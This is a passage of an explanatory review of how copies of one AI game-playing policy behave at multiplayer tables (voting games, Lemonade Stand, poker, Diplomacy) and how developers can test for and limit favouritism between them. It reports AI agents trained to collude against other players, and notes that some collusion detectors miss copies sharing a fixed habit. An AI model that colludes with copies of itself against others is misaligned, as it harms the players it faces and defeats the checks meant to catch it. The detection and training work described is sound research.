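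Opponents who play identically but can adapt quickly can be just as dangerous. In the voting game, two such opponents can make any player lose at least ½ per round by both choosing the number that player picks less often. Ge and colleagues conclude that no fixed strategy is safe in every game, so a player who wants to guarantee an equal share has to model its opponents. The best reply to the opponents' shared strategy may not be part of any equilibrium.

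An outsider facing n − 1 copies of a frozen policy can get back to an equal share by learning their habits, because the copies all use the same strategy and don't adapt. This holds as long as the copies make their random choices independently and the seats rotate. Studying a pair that shares a fresh coin toss every round would not help. Fixed seats can also prevent the outsider from recovering an equal share, since copies that know their seat numbers could play different parts, such as one always choosing 0 and another always choosing 1 in the minority game.

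The paper also proves how quickly a player can catch up against opponents who never change. The player uses Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight on each action and raises the weights of actions that would have done well. Over T rounds, Hedge's average payoff falls short of the best single action's by an amount proportional to 1/√T.

Let V be the total change in the player's possible payoffs over the T rounds as opponents drift. A more elaborate algorithm comes within roughly (V/T)^⅓ of the best reply in every round. A player can also copy one chosen opponent's move from the previous round, which keeps its expected average within (V + 1)/T of an equal share. With V = 10 and T = 10,000, the copying player falls short by at most 0.0011. Ge and colleagues prove that neither rate can improve by much in the worst case. A copying player aims only for an equal share, but copying may be the better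 choice if the opponents change too quickly for the player to learn a good reply.

Ge and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic on large gaming platforms. If a site seats players for an n-player game at random from a pool of N people, facing n − 1 of them is almost the same as facing n − 1 players who all use the pool's average strategy. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, which for a pool of 1,000 is 0.002 in a three-player game and 0.032 in a six-player game. One player also has little effect on how the whole pool plays.

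This argument depends on random seating. Suppose half of a large pool always picks 0 and the other half always picks 1. An outsider who draws two opponents at random has an average payoff of 0 whichever number it picks, because its losses when it's alone cancel its gains when it's in a majority of two. If the site instead seats copies from the same training run together, the outsider always faces a matching pair. It disagrees with them half the time and loses ½ on average. The policies are the same as before, but each pair of opponents now shares a number that the outsider doesn't know.

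### Two games that self-play gets wrong

To test self-play, Ge and colleagues fixed the two opponents in the voting game at picking 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. The best reply is always to pick 1. They compared Hedge, playing directly against these opponents, with simplified versions of the training recipes behind existing programs for poker, mahjong and other games. One version of self-play started from scratch. Another started from the opponents' exact strategy, and a third did the same but added a penalty for moving away from it. These are the results of 100 runs of each:

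| Training method | Runs that ended at always 0 | Runs that ended at always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
| Self-play from the opponents' strategy | 48% | 52% |
| The same, with the weakest penalty | 50% | 50% |
| The same, with the strongest penalty | 42% | 58% |
| Hedge against the opponents | 0% | 100% |

Chance alone would move these percentages by about five points between sets of 100 runs, so the self-play versions are hard to tell apart, although a strong penalty may help a little.

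Even the versions that started at 51% did little better than a coin toss because of the update rule. On each step, the program samples the actions of the two imagined opponents. If they choose different numbers, the policy doesn't change. If they agree, it moves towards their number. At p = 0.51, they agree on 1 about 26% of the time and on 0 about 24% of the time. With the paper's step size, agreement on the first step raises p to about 0.71 or lowers it to about 0.31. The next opponents are copies of the changed policy, so if they agree, it will probably be on the same number. Hedge's opponents stay at 0.51 whatever it does, so the effect of an unlucky start fades.

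Always picking 1 against these opponents earns 0.0098 per round, and always picking 0 loses 0.0102. The paper reports +0.01 for Hedge and −0.01 for self-play, but the self-play figure covers only the runs that ended at 0, the worse of the two outcomes. Averaged over all its runs, self-play from scratch earned about zero. These amounts are small because the opponents pick between 0 and 1 almost uniformly at random. If they had always picked 1, the runs that ended at 0 would have lost 1 per round.

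Hedge's final strategy was no safer than the self-play strategies against other opponents. Two opponents trained to beat it took 1 per round from it, as they did from every self-play strategy. Hedge had found a good reply only to the opponents it learned from.

The second game has 30 players and three actions, A, B and C. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, then B beats A and C, and A beats C. Otherwise C beats A and B, and B beats A. Everyone who picked the top action collects 1, and everyone who picked the middle action collects 1 from those at the bottom, who split the loss. The 29 opponents choose A about 40% of the time, B 60% and C almost never.

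Self-play ended up always choosing C in every version. If many copies choose A, then B does best, so A becomes less common. When A's share falls below a fifth, C starts to win and takes over. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium, but a lone C player among these opponents finishes at the bottom and has to pay about a dozen A players nearly by itself. It averaged −12.67, while Hedge, which learned to choose B, averaged 1.00. (The paper gives the voting payoffs in hundredths but these in whole units, so the gap isn't comparable to the one in the voting game. The payoff rule itself gives about −13 for a typical round.)

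Here the self-play policy is the newcomer, and it loses because of its habit. At a table with 29 copies of that policy, the outsider would lose instead. If it chose A or B, as the opponents above nearly always do, it would lose 29 and each copy would gain 1.

Ge and colleagues designed both tests to make self-play fail. They left out the search that full game-playing systems do during play, which may correct some bad habits. The tests therefore show that self-play can settle on a losing habit even against fixed opponents, but not how often this happens in games people actually play.

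### Equilibria that don't mix

Voters with clashing habits can at least see what the others prefer and switch. The Lemonade Stand Game has many more conventions to choose from. Brown and Sandholm's version has points on a ring. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a tournament version in which three sellers set up stands on the beach around an island. Every night, all three choose at the same time from twelve spots, numbered like a clock. A seller earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. If two share a spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12, and if all three do, each gets 8. The payoffs always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8.

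A seller between two others earns the length of the stretch between them, wherever it stands in that stretch. Three separate stands are in equilibrium if no gap between neighbours is longer than 6, so there are many equilibria.

Suppose three copies that know their seat numbers have settled on 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and earn 8 each. An outsider then takes the third seat. In its own training run, the copies settled on 5, 9 and 1 o'clock, so it sets up at 1 o'clock, between the two remaining copies. It earns 4, while they earn 9 and 11. Each seller is playing its part in an equilibrium, but the outsider's equilibrium is different from the copies'. In the worst case, the three stands are at consecutive hours, and the middle seller gets 2 while the others get 11 each.

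Two sellers can also cooperate against the third by standing opposite each other. The third then earns 6 wherever it stands, and the pair shares the other 18. If the pair is at 12 and 6 o'clock and the third seller is at 3, each member of the pair gets 9. If the third seller moves to 4 o'clock, the seller at 12 gains 1 and the seller at 6 loses 1. If it moves to 2 o'clock, the reverse happens. The third seller is therefore a kingmaker, because it can choose which of the two earns more without changing its own earnings.

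Nine teams entered programs in each of the 2009 and 2010 tournaments for this game, which lasted 100 rounds. Two sellers were opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with 22.9% under random play. A player earned less than 6 in 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% under random play.

Programs by different designers can find a convention together without shared training if they have time to watch each other and there is an obvious place to meet. But an outsider that arrives with a fixed habit and plays only one round can't do this.

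*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) presents TeamUP, a program for this game that looks for a partner. It estimates whether each opponent tends to stay put or to follow someone else, then learns which of its own moves tend to bring about a partnership. If several replies are equally good for TeamUP, it picks the one that most helps the player it wants as a partner. It thus uses a kingmaker's choice, which doesn't affect its own payoff, to encourage cooperation. When run against the programs from the 2009 tournament, TeamUP finished ahead of the actual winner. Unlike the copies in the voting game, TeamUP cooperates because its designers programmed it to.

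### When self-play strategies carry over to strangers

MacQueen and Wright used their Offense-Defense game to show how two attackers can turn on a relaxed defender. They also proved that if a game with many players meets two conditions, a self-play strategy can lose only a limited amount against strangers.

The splitting condition requires the game to be close to a collection of two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players. In this split version, every player uses the same strategy in all its pairings, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from them. Let δ be the largest difference, over all players and strategy choices, between a player's payoff in the real game and in the split version.

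The stability condition requires that, at every exact or approximate equilibrium of the split version, no player can gain more than γ in any single pairing by switching to a strategy chosen for that pairing alone.

If both conditions hold, a strategy from self-play in an n-player game earns at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less against the worst possible opponents than it did in training. The proof returns to the two-player algebra. If a player's payoff is a sum of separate pairings, its opponents can't combine to do more damage than they would do one at a time. In each pairing the total is fixed, so an opponent can take from the player only what it gains itself, which is at most γ. There are n − 1 pairings. Moving from the real game to the split version and back adds an error of at most δ each way.

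The result applies to any self-play algorithm that does about as well in the long run as it would have by sticking to any single strategy. Such learners don't always reach a Nash equilibrium, because their actions can become correlated as they respond to the same history. In one of the paper's examples, two players who coordinate this way average ½ each, but they average −¼ each if they play the same mixes of actions independently. A strategy that did well in training can therefore fail even against opponents from the same training run. This can't happen in a game that splits exactly into constant-sum games between pairs of players, where each player's own mix of actions is part of a Nash equilibrium.

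The voting game fails the splitting condition. If the other two players both pick a player's number, that player gets 0, so each of them would have to contribute 0. If both pick the other number, the player loses 1, so each would have to contribute −½. When the other two pick different numbers, these contributions add up to −½, but the player gets +½. The game is symmetric across both numbers and all three seats, so its closest split version is one in which every player gets −¼ whatever anyone does. That makes δ = ¾, so the guarantee limits a player's loss only to 1½, while the most a player can lose is 1.

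A perfect split isn't enough either. Take a game in which A and B have no choices and a third player, T, chooses between actions a and b:

| | Pairing of T and A | Pairing of T and B | T's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T plays a | A +1, T −1 | B −1, T +1 | 0 |
| T plays b | A −1, T +1 | B +1, T −1 | 0 |

Here δ = 0, and T gets 0 whatever it does, so every strategy of T is an equilibrium strategy. Suppose T always played a during training, so A earned 1. If a different T then plays b, A's payoff drops to −1. The stability condition covers this risk because it applies to each pairing separately. In its pairing with A, T could gain 2 by switching from a to b, so γ is 2. A has only one pairing, so the guarantee limits A's loss to 2, which is exactly what A can lose.

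The seller at 3 o'clock makes the same kind of choice when it moves towards one of its rivals. In Offense-Defense, each attacker could gain one unit in its pairing with the relaxed defender, so γ is one unit. The defender has two pairings, so its two-unit loss is within the guarantee.

### How close is poker?

MacQueen and Wright used three-player Leduc poker to test whether poker meets the conditions. The game has eight cards, two betting rounds, one private card per player and one public card. They trained strategies with CFR+, a self-play algorithm that tracks how much better each action would have done and plays the actions with the highest totals more often. In each of 30 experiments they trained 30 sets of strategies from different random starting points, 900 in all. They then searched for a split version of the game that fitted how these strategies played against each other.

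On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, in the game's payoff units. The guarantee then limits losses against strategies from the other runs to about 0.026. The bounds were between 1.89 and 3.05 times as large as the largest measured losses. At least in this game, strategies from separate runs could play each other without losing much.

These numbers apply only to the part of the game that the CFR+ strategies reach. MacQueen and Wright justify this restriction with a made-up game called Bad Card. A player with a bad card can win the pot only if both players with good cards fold, and no sum of two-player games can reproduce that rule. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and once players rule it out, the game splits exactly into two-player games. Poker may be similar, with sensible players staying in a region where it is nearly a set of two-player games.

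The guarantee was measured only against outsiders trained with the same algorithm, so it may not hold against humans, weak players or programs trained another way. The 30 strategies in each experiment were also fairly similar. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the two most different strategies in an experiment were only about 0.22 apart on average. The low losses may be partly due to training runs that happened to produce similar strategies.

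For contrast, the same analysis was run on a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands was dealt and can signal it to the other two with one of two actions. If both guess correctly, everyone gets 1; otherwise everyone gets 0. Either signal can stand for either hand, and different runs settled on different codes. When players from runs with different codes met, they lost the whole payoff of 1. The best split version gave everyone ½ regardless of their actions, with δ = ½, so the guarantee allowed a loss of 1.

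MacQueen and Wright conjecture that full Texas hold 'em resembles Leduc poker in this respect, which would help explain Pluribus's success, but the game is too large for them to check. Announcing Pluribus, Facebook AI (2019) similarly but less formally explained that poker offers players little opportunity to communicate and collude. It acknowledged that existing self-play algorithms can fail in very simple coordination games. In Diplomacy, where players depend much more on each other's support, an agent trained purely by self-play did well against copies of itself but badly against agents that played like humans.

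### An equilibrium player among strangers

An equilibrium strategy may do well in practice even without any guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* offers the most direct evidence. Its agent plays one of the equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker that Szafron and colleagues found. The opponents were ten programs from a university class project that used neural networks, opponent modelling, fixed rules and self-play. Every group of three programs played in all six seating orders. Each match lasted 3,000 hands, and every seating order used the same cards to reduce the effect of luck.

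The equilibrium agent came first, winning about 281,000 chips to the next best program's 254,000. It didn't adapt to its opponents, though some of them tried to adapt. So a player can sometimes do well without modeling its opponents, even though Ge and colleagues prove that it has to model them in the worst case.

It is less clear how far this result extends. More than half of the losses came from one very weak program, so the ranking depended heavily on how many chips each program could win from it. The published scores also add up to −1.77, although they should add up to zero in a zero-sum game, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its conclusions are modest, however, and it says that more extensive experiments would be needed to test whether the result holds in other games.

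The choice of equilibrium matters little in Kuhn poker. Two versions of the agent, one using b = 0 as Player 2 and the other b = ¼, both scored 2.81. That choice is worth only about 1/96 of a chip per hand, according to the earlier analysis of the game, whereas a player who chooses the wrong equilibrium in the voting game loses a full unit every round.

The test also had only one equilibrium agent at each table, so it didn't measure how a class-project program would do against two copies of the agent, the situation where shared habits would matter most.

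## Testing for favouritism between copies, and training choices that limit it

When two copies play against an outsider and both finish ahead, they may be favouring each other, but they may also be stronger players or have had better seats. Or they may share a habit that hurts anyone who lacks it, as in the voting game, without either copy trying to help the other.

A shared habit is easy to mistake for collusion. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) matched Solly, a program trained for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. It suggested there might be "a subtle form of collusion" between the copies because both maximised expected value and took every bid at face value. But this shows only that they played the same way, which didn't much help the second copy. It lost 12 points per 100 rounds. Testing whether it mattered that the two were copies would require replacing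 one with a different model of similar strength.

### One against the rest, in both directions

The most common design plays one copy of agent A against n − 1 copies of agent B, and then one copy of B against n − 1 copies of A. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) does this with Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, played here without talking. A win scores 1, and if a game runs too long, the surviving players split the point. Scores therefore always sum to 1, and an equal share is one seventh, or 14.3%.

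If A and B differ only in that A is stronger, a lone A should score above 14.3% and a lone B below it. For example, one agent trained with the IBR method averaged 20.3% against six trained with FPPI-1, while one FPPI-1 agent averaged 7.4% against six IBR agents. If both lone agents score below 14.3%, strength can't be the whole explanation. Results for a third method, FPPI-2, come close to this pattern. One FPPI-2 agent averaged 13.8% against six IBR agents, and one IBR agent averaged 10.9% against six FPPI-2 agents. The first shortfall is no bigger than the half-point margin of error, so this is weak evidence that being outnumbered lowered scores. Even a clear result would not show whether the six had ganged up on the newcomer or merely shared habits it didn't know.

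The same paper tests a lone agent against six opponents drawn independently from a pool of 15 agents, each trained by a different method. Opponents drawn this way are much less likely to share a habit than six copies of one agent.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) calls these set-ups "resident" mode, where the players under test outnumber the unfamiliar ones, and "visitor" mode, where the unfamiliar players outnumber those under test. Only the players under test count towards the score. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps both modes and describes visitor mode as a way to test whether a newcomer can observe the others' conventions and follow them without retraining. The 2021 version also has a "universalization" mode, in which one policy plays every seat. In a symmetric constant-sum game, every policy's average score in that mode is the equal share,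 so the mode can't reveal favouritism.

### Moving the players between seats

In poker, the order of acting makes some seats better than others, but players' habits can also create a seat advantage that isn't in the rules. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had pairs of language models play matching pennies, a two-player game in which one side wins if the choices match, the other wins if they don't, and neither has a built-in advantage. When the models answered directly, the player in seat A gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds. When they reasoned first, the advantage moved to seat B in eleven of twelve pairings. A developer can't correct for this using each seat's theoretical value, so the players have to change seats.

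In card games, testers can also replay the same deals. *Game Arena* (2026), which tests language models at two-player poker, plays 10,000 deals for each pair of models and then plays them again with the hands swapped. A game with two copies and an outsider needs three versions of each deal, one with the outsider in each seat, and a game with three different players needs six.

The naming game, in which two players who name each other gain ½ each while the third loses 1, shows what can go wrong with fixed seats. Earlier, a policy that knew its seat number learned to have seats 1 and 2 always name each other, while seat 3 named either of them half the time. Suppose two copies of this policy play an outsider who names at random:

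| Seats of the two copies | Copies' total payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | −⅜ | +⅜ |
| 2 and 3 | −⅜ | +⅜ |
| Average | +1/12 | −1/12 |

The copy in seat 1 names the player in seat 2 just as often when that player is the outsider as when it is the other copy. When the outsider takes seat 2, the other copy is usually the one left out. A developer who always put the copies in seats 1 and 2 would conclude that they strongly favoured each other, but almost all of this apparent favouritism disappears when the results are averaged over the three seatings.

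### Replacing a copy with an equally strong player

A developer can measure how much it matters that two players are copies by replacing one of them with an equally strong player from a separate training run. This is usually an agent trained with the same recipe from a different random starting point.

Take the voting game as an illustration. Two copies from one training run average ¼ each against an outsider from another run, which loses ½, because the two runs settle on different numbers half the time. If a player from a third run replaces one copy, any given player is in a majority of two with probability ½ and alone with probability ¼, and its average payoff is

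½ × ½ − ¼ × 1 = 0

| Players at the table | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies and an outsider | +¼ | +¼ | −½ |
| Three players from three runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair of copies is ahead by ½ in total. Strength can't explain this, because players from separate runs all average the equal share against each other, and seating can't either, because the game is symmetric. The whole advantage comes from a shared habit. The test therefore measures how much copies gain from playing with each other, but the gain alone isn't evidence that they intend to help each other.

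*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made this kind of comparison in two-player games. It trained several pairs of agents separately, then paired every first player with every second player. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average total reward of partners that trained together and O is the average for partners that didn't. On a small laser-tag map, agents lost 34.2% of their reward with a partner from another run, and the largest loss was 71.7%. There was no loss in two other games, where the players didn't need to coordinate.

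This formula would always give zero in a constant-sum game, because the players' total reward never changes. The comparison has to leave out at least one seat, as the voting example does by adding up only the pair's payoffs.

The Diplomacy experiments also included a version of this test, in which one agent played six agents that the same method had produced in a different run. The lone agent averaged 14.4%, 12.9% and 12.7% for the three methods, at most about 1.6 percentage points below an equal one-seventh share. The gap may be small because all the runs used a policy that imitates human players, which may have given the agents similar habits.

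### Hiding who is who

A shared habit works whether or not the copies know about each other, but favouritism based on recognition requires a copy to know which player is its partner. A developer can tell the two apart by hiding the players' names and reshuffling the seats before every round.

In the voting game, this changes nothing. A copy that always picks 1 doesn't need to know who else is at the table, and the pair keeps its advantage of ½. In the naming game, suppose two copies can see each other's labels and have learned to name each other, which earns them 1 in total. Without labels they have to guess. If all three players name at random, each of the three possible couples forms a quarter of the time. The copies gain 1 together when they find each other, and lose ½ together when either of them pairs up with the outsider:

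¼ × 1 − ¼ × ½ − ¼ × ½ = 0

The drop from 1 to 0 is the part of the advantage due to recognition. Any advantage that remains after shuffling must come from something else, such as a shared habit. A developer can also swap the labels so that the outsider appears under the copy's name. If the favours then go to the outsider, the copies were responding to the label. The copies might still recognise each other by how they play, but shuffling after every round gives them little time to do so.

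*Agent Island* (2026) uses anonymous names in an elimination game between seven randomly chosen language models. Five rounds of voting leave two players, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. These five are kingmakers because they can no longer win themselves, so the game would be a good place to test for favouritism between copies.

### Measuring each player's effect on the others

These tests need control over who plays whom, but someone running an online poker site has only the records of games that people chose to play. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a method for such records that measures how each action affects every player at the table.

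The calculation starts with a value function, which estimates each player's expected payoff from any point in the game. One way to get this estimate is to assume that everyone plays a fixed base strategy from then on. Each action by player k changes every player's estimate. C(j, k), the effect of k on j, is the sum of the changes to player j's estimate over all of k's actions. The cards count as the actions of an extra player, chance.

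Here is their example for one game, where each column shows the effects of one player's actions:

| | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals and scores add up only with +1. Every column sums to zero because the game is zero-sum. C won 30, mostly by luck. A and B both lost, but they helped each other, which the final scores could not have shown.

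They turn the table into two scores for each pair of players. The total impact score adds up the pair's effects on itself and on each other:

C(A, A) + C(A, B) + C(B, A) + C(B, B) = −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12

The marginal impact score measures how much better each member treats its partner than it treats the others, on average. Here A's actions were worth 8 to B and −5 to C, and B's actions were worth 13 to A and −7 to C, so the score is

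(8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33

To test the scores, the researchers needed players known to collude. They trained these players with counterfactual regret minimisation, a self-play algorithm, on a three-player version of limit Texas hold 'em shortened to two betting rounds. The algorithm maximised each colluder's own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. Against a player trained on its own winnings alone, the colluders had an average advantage of about 53 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

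The population had 14 players, with a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two types were partners who colluded whenever they met and otherwise played normally. Two others were "accidental" colluders, which always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat to their right, or to their left. Every possible trio played a million hands. The scores of all 91 pairs had a margin of error of about 15, and with one of the two value functions that they tried, the highest were these:

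| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluding partners | 100.6 | 109.2 |
| Weak colluding partners | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Strong and weak players who favour the right | 37.5 | 119.6 |
| Strong players who favour the left and the right | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| Next highest pair | 9.2 | 5.4 |

The method found both pairs of real colluders, including the weak pair, who lost money overall and would not have stood out by their winnings. It still ranked them near the top with 100,000 hands per trio. However, the highest marginal impact score went to two players who shared a habit of favouring the right, although neither was looking for the other.

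Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way of choosing which players a human should investigate, and this caution is essential for copies of one policy. In the voting game, suppose the base strategy is a coin flip and the choices are counted one at a time, the two copies' first and then the outsider's. The first copy's choice of 1 doesn't change anyone's expected payoff. The second copy's choice of 1 raises each copy's expected payoff by ¼ and lowers the outsider's by ½. The pair gets a total impact score of ½ and a marginal impact score of ¾, even though both copies choose 1 only out of habit.

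Bonjour and colleagues instead measure the mutual information between players' actions, or how much one player's action reveals about another's. This would detect two voters who follow a shared coin toss. But if both copies always pick 1, neither action varies, so the mutual information is zero even though the pair takes just as much from the outsider on average. An investigator would have to combine the records of several training runs to notice that copies always agree and strangers often don't.

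### Training on each seat's own payoff

Developers can prevent some favouritism between copies during training. The simplest choice is the own-seat update, which doesn't reward copies for helping each other. The poker experiment is good evidence for this, because the same algorithm produced normal players when it maximised each player's own winnings and colluders when it added 0.9 times a partner's winnings to that objective.

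Copies trained only on their own payoffs give up whatever they could have gained by ganging up, which was about 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand in that experiment. When a copy has no partner at the table and its opponents each play for themselves, there is no obvious loss of strength. But training on own payoffs doesn't prevent the copies from sharing habits, and it gives a kingmaker no reason to treat the other players evenly.

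### Hiding identities during training

Hiding which players are copies prevents a policy from learning to favour them by name. Random seating also keeps copies from forming alliances with fixed partners. There seems to be no published comparison of the same training method with and without visible identities in a constant-sum game, so the case for hiding them rests mostly on small examples such as the naming game.

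Hiding too much about the other players makes a policy weaker. A poker player has to know when it will act, so a developer should hide the other players' identities but leave their seats visible. Hiding identities still prevents the policy from using what it learned about an opponent in earlier games. *Game Arena* gives its models the full history of previous hands because adapting to opponents is a large part of poker.

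The hold 'em population included two kinds of defender. One played a defensive strategy only when both colluders were at its table, and the other played it all the time. The strong versions won 32.4 and 20.1 thousandths of a big blind per hand respectively, compared with 32.1 for a strong player who never defended. Defending all the time therefore reduced winnings by about 12 thousandths. The selective defender avoided this loss, but only because the researchers had told it who the colluders were.

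### Training against independent runs

*Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) describes population play as training several policies in parallel from different random starting points, where each policy's opponents come from a randomly chosen member of the group.

In the voting game, this would lead the whole group to choose the same number, because every policy would move towards whichever number is more common across all the runs. Copies would then have no advantage over players from other runs in the group. But a player from outside the group could still habitually choose the other number and lose 1 per round, so the convention would only have spread to more players.

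The evidence from larger games is mostly encouraging, though none of it comes from constant-sum games with three or more separate players. On the small laser-tag map, training against a population cut the loss with unfamiliar partners from 34.2% to 5.5%. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents' Elo ratings in Capture the Flag rose from 751 with self-play to 936 with two policies and 1,145 with sixteen. Larger populations also helped in the cooking game Overcooked but made no difference in two other games.

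So this choice may make agents stronger. Its main drawback is computing time, because training sixteen policies takes about sixteen times as long as training one if each trains for as long as before.

### Adapting to the opponents at the table

Adapting protects outsiders from the copies' shared habits under the conditions that Ge and colleagues identified. In the voting game, an outsider who repeats a copy's previous move loses ½ on average in the first round and nothing after that, so its average loss over 100 rounds is 0.005 per round.

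A policy that keeps learning after training may need a long time to adapt in a complicated game, and it is somewhat exposed to opponents who change their play on purpose. MacQueen and Wright study policies that stop learning after training, partly because their guarantee then also covers the first games of a policy that keeps learning. They point out that those first games matter in safety-critical settings.

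If the copies adapt too, this might help them instead, because two copies that remember earlier rounds could learn to return each other's favours. Neither the voting game nor the poker experiments test for this.

### Scoring by rank

Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) point to kingmaking in three-player tic-tac-toe in *Colosseum RL*. The first player to make a line wins, and the other two lose equally. Ranking the losers would give some kingmakers a reason to compete for second place.

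Rank scoring can also make a player too cautious. Suppose first, second and third place are worth 1, 0 and −1. A player can settle for a certain second place, or take a risk that wins 40% of the time and otherwise finishes last. The risk is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

so the player settles for second. If only winning counts, the risk is worth 0.4 and second place nothing. A policy trained on ranks would then give up a 40% chance of winning whenever it faced this choice in a winner-take-all tournament.

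Shmakov and colleagues rank players in four-player Tron, where each player tries to make the others crash, but only to compare trained agents. During training, they reward agents for surviving each move and give a bonus for finishing first. They don't compare agents trained on rank with agents trained only to win, and no one else seems to have published that comparison for copies of one policy. So it is unknown how much rank scoring would reduce kingmaking in practice, or how many fewer games agents trained on it would win.

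## Evidence from poker, Diplomacy, mahjong and free-for-all games

Unlike the voting game, poker and Diplomacy are far too large to solve by hand, so the evidence from them is mostly match results. Most of these matches put one player against several copies of another. If the lone player loses, the cause may be the copies' strength, their shared habits or an alliance between them.

### Pluribus at a six-player table

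In each training round, Pluribus picked a seat and simulated a hand with its current strategy in all six seats. It then went back over the chosen seat's decisions and calculated how much more or less that seat would have won with each alternative action. As in CFR+, actions that would have won more became more likely. This is an own-seat update because the calculation used only the chosen seat's winnings.

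Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two formats. In one, five professionals played against a single copy for 10,000 hands over 12 days, with the five drawn each day from a pool of 13. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck:

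| | Five professionals, one copy | One professional, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 (5,000 for each of two players) |
| Average win for Pluribus | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |
| Chance of such a result if Pluribus had no edge | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Elias lost 40 per hand, with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20. Ferguson's result alone is too uncertain to show that Pluribus was ahead of him.

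Brown and Sandholm write that the five copies of Pluribus "could not intentionally collude against the human player", because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and doesn't know who they are. That rules out favours for a recognised partner and favours repaid later in the match, but not a shared habit, since all five play the same strategy from the same training run.

The two formats can be compared to look for such a habit. Suppose a copy wins d per hand on average from each professional at its table, whoever else is sitting there. A lone copy facing five professionals then wins 5d, and a lone professional facing five copies loses 5d, so both formats should give the same number. If the copies' habits fitted together at the professional's expense, the lone professional would lose more than the lone copy wins. (Habits that the professionals share with each other would push the difference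 the same way.) The difference and its standard error are

32 − 48 = −16

√(25² + 15²) ≈ 29

The lone professionals lost a little less, so there is no sign of an advantage from being copies. But two standard errors either side of the difference gives a range from −74 to +42, and an extra loss of 40 would exceed the whole loss that Brown and Sandholm measured. The two lone professionals were also not among the 13 in the other format, so they may have been stronger or weaker players.

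The single copy's win over five professionals is easier to interpret because the copy had no partner at the table. Playing strength is the simplest explanation of that win, and it is enough to explain the result with five copies and one professional too. This explanation also fits the experiments in Leduc poker, where strategies from separate training runs lost little against each other. A sharper test would be to replace four of the five copies with equally strong programs from other runs and see whether the professional did any better.

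Poker may be a mild test of coalition play. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* points out that players often fold early until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and a player can hardly win without allies.

### How seven powers help and hurt each other

Diplomacy's seven players each control one European power. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres, which let a player keep more units. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, which most of the research uses, players can communicate only through their orders.

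All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a unit can't push into a province against equal resistance. If France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, neither army moves. If France's army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy also attacks Marseille from Piedmont, the support fails and nobody enters Burgundy. Italy has then helped Germany without any agreement between them.

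A unit can also support another power's unit, which is the main way for players to cooperate in the no-press version. The two orders have to match exactly, so if Italy supports a German move to Burgundy and Germany orders a different move, the support is wasted. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can produce many incompatible equilibria. Two powers that want to attack a third must coordinate on which unit attacks, which one supports and in which region, and each choice may be stable once everyone expects it. A player who learned a different choice will support moves that the other power doesn't order.

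The payoffs in Diplomacy add up to 1, so an equal share among the seven players is again 14.3%. A player who reaches 18 centres gets the whole point. If the game ends in a draw, one common rule splits the point equally among the survivors. Three survivors then get ⅓ each, but two of them could get ½ each by eliminating the third, the same temptation as in Matching.

The other common rule, sum-of-squares scoring, gives each player the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. This rule leaves small powers with nearly free choices. Suppose two powers have 15 centres each and a third has 4. If the small power's support lets one of the big ones take a centre from the other, the scores change as follows:

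| | Centres before | Score before | Centres after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power it helps | 15 | 48.3% | 16 | 54.7% |
| Power it hurts | 15 | 48.3% | 14 | 41.9% |
| Small power | 4 | 3.43% | 4 | 3.42% |

The small power gives up about 0.01 percentage points and moves more than six points from one neighbour to the other. (Scores are rounded.) A learner would find that loss very hard to notice, so its choice could easily depend on habit.

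### Do copies support each other more than people do?

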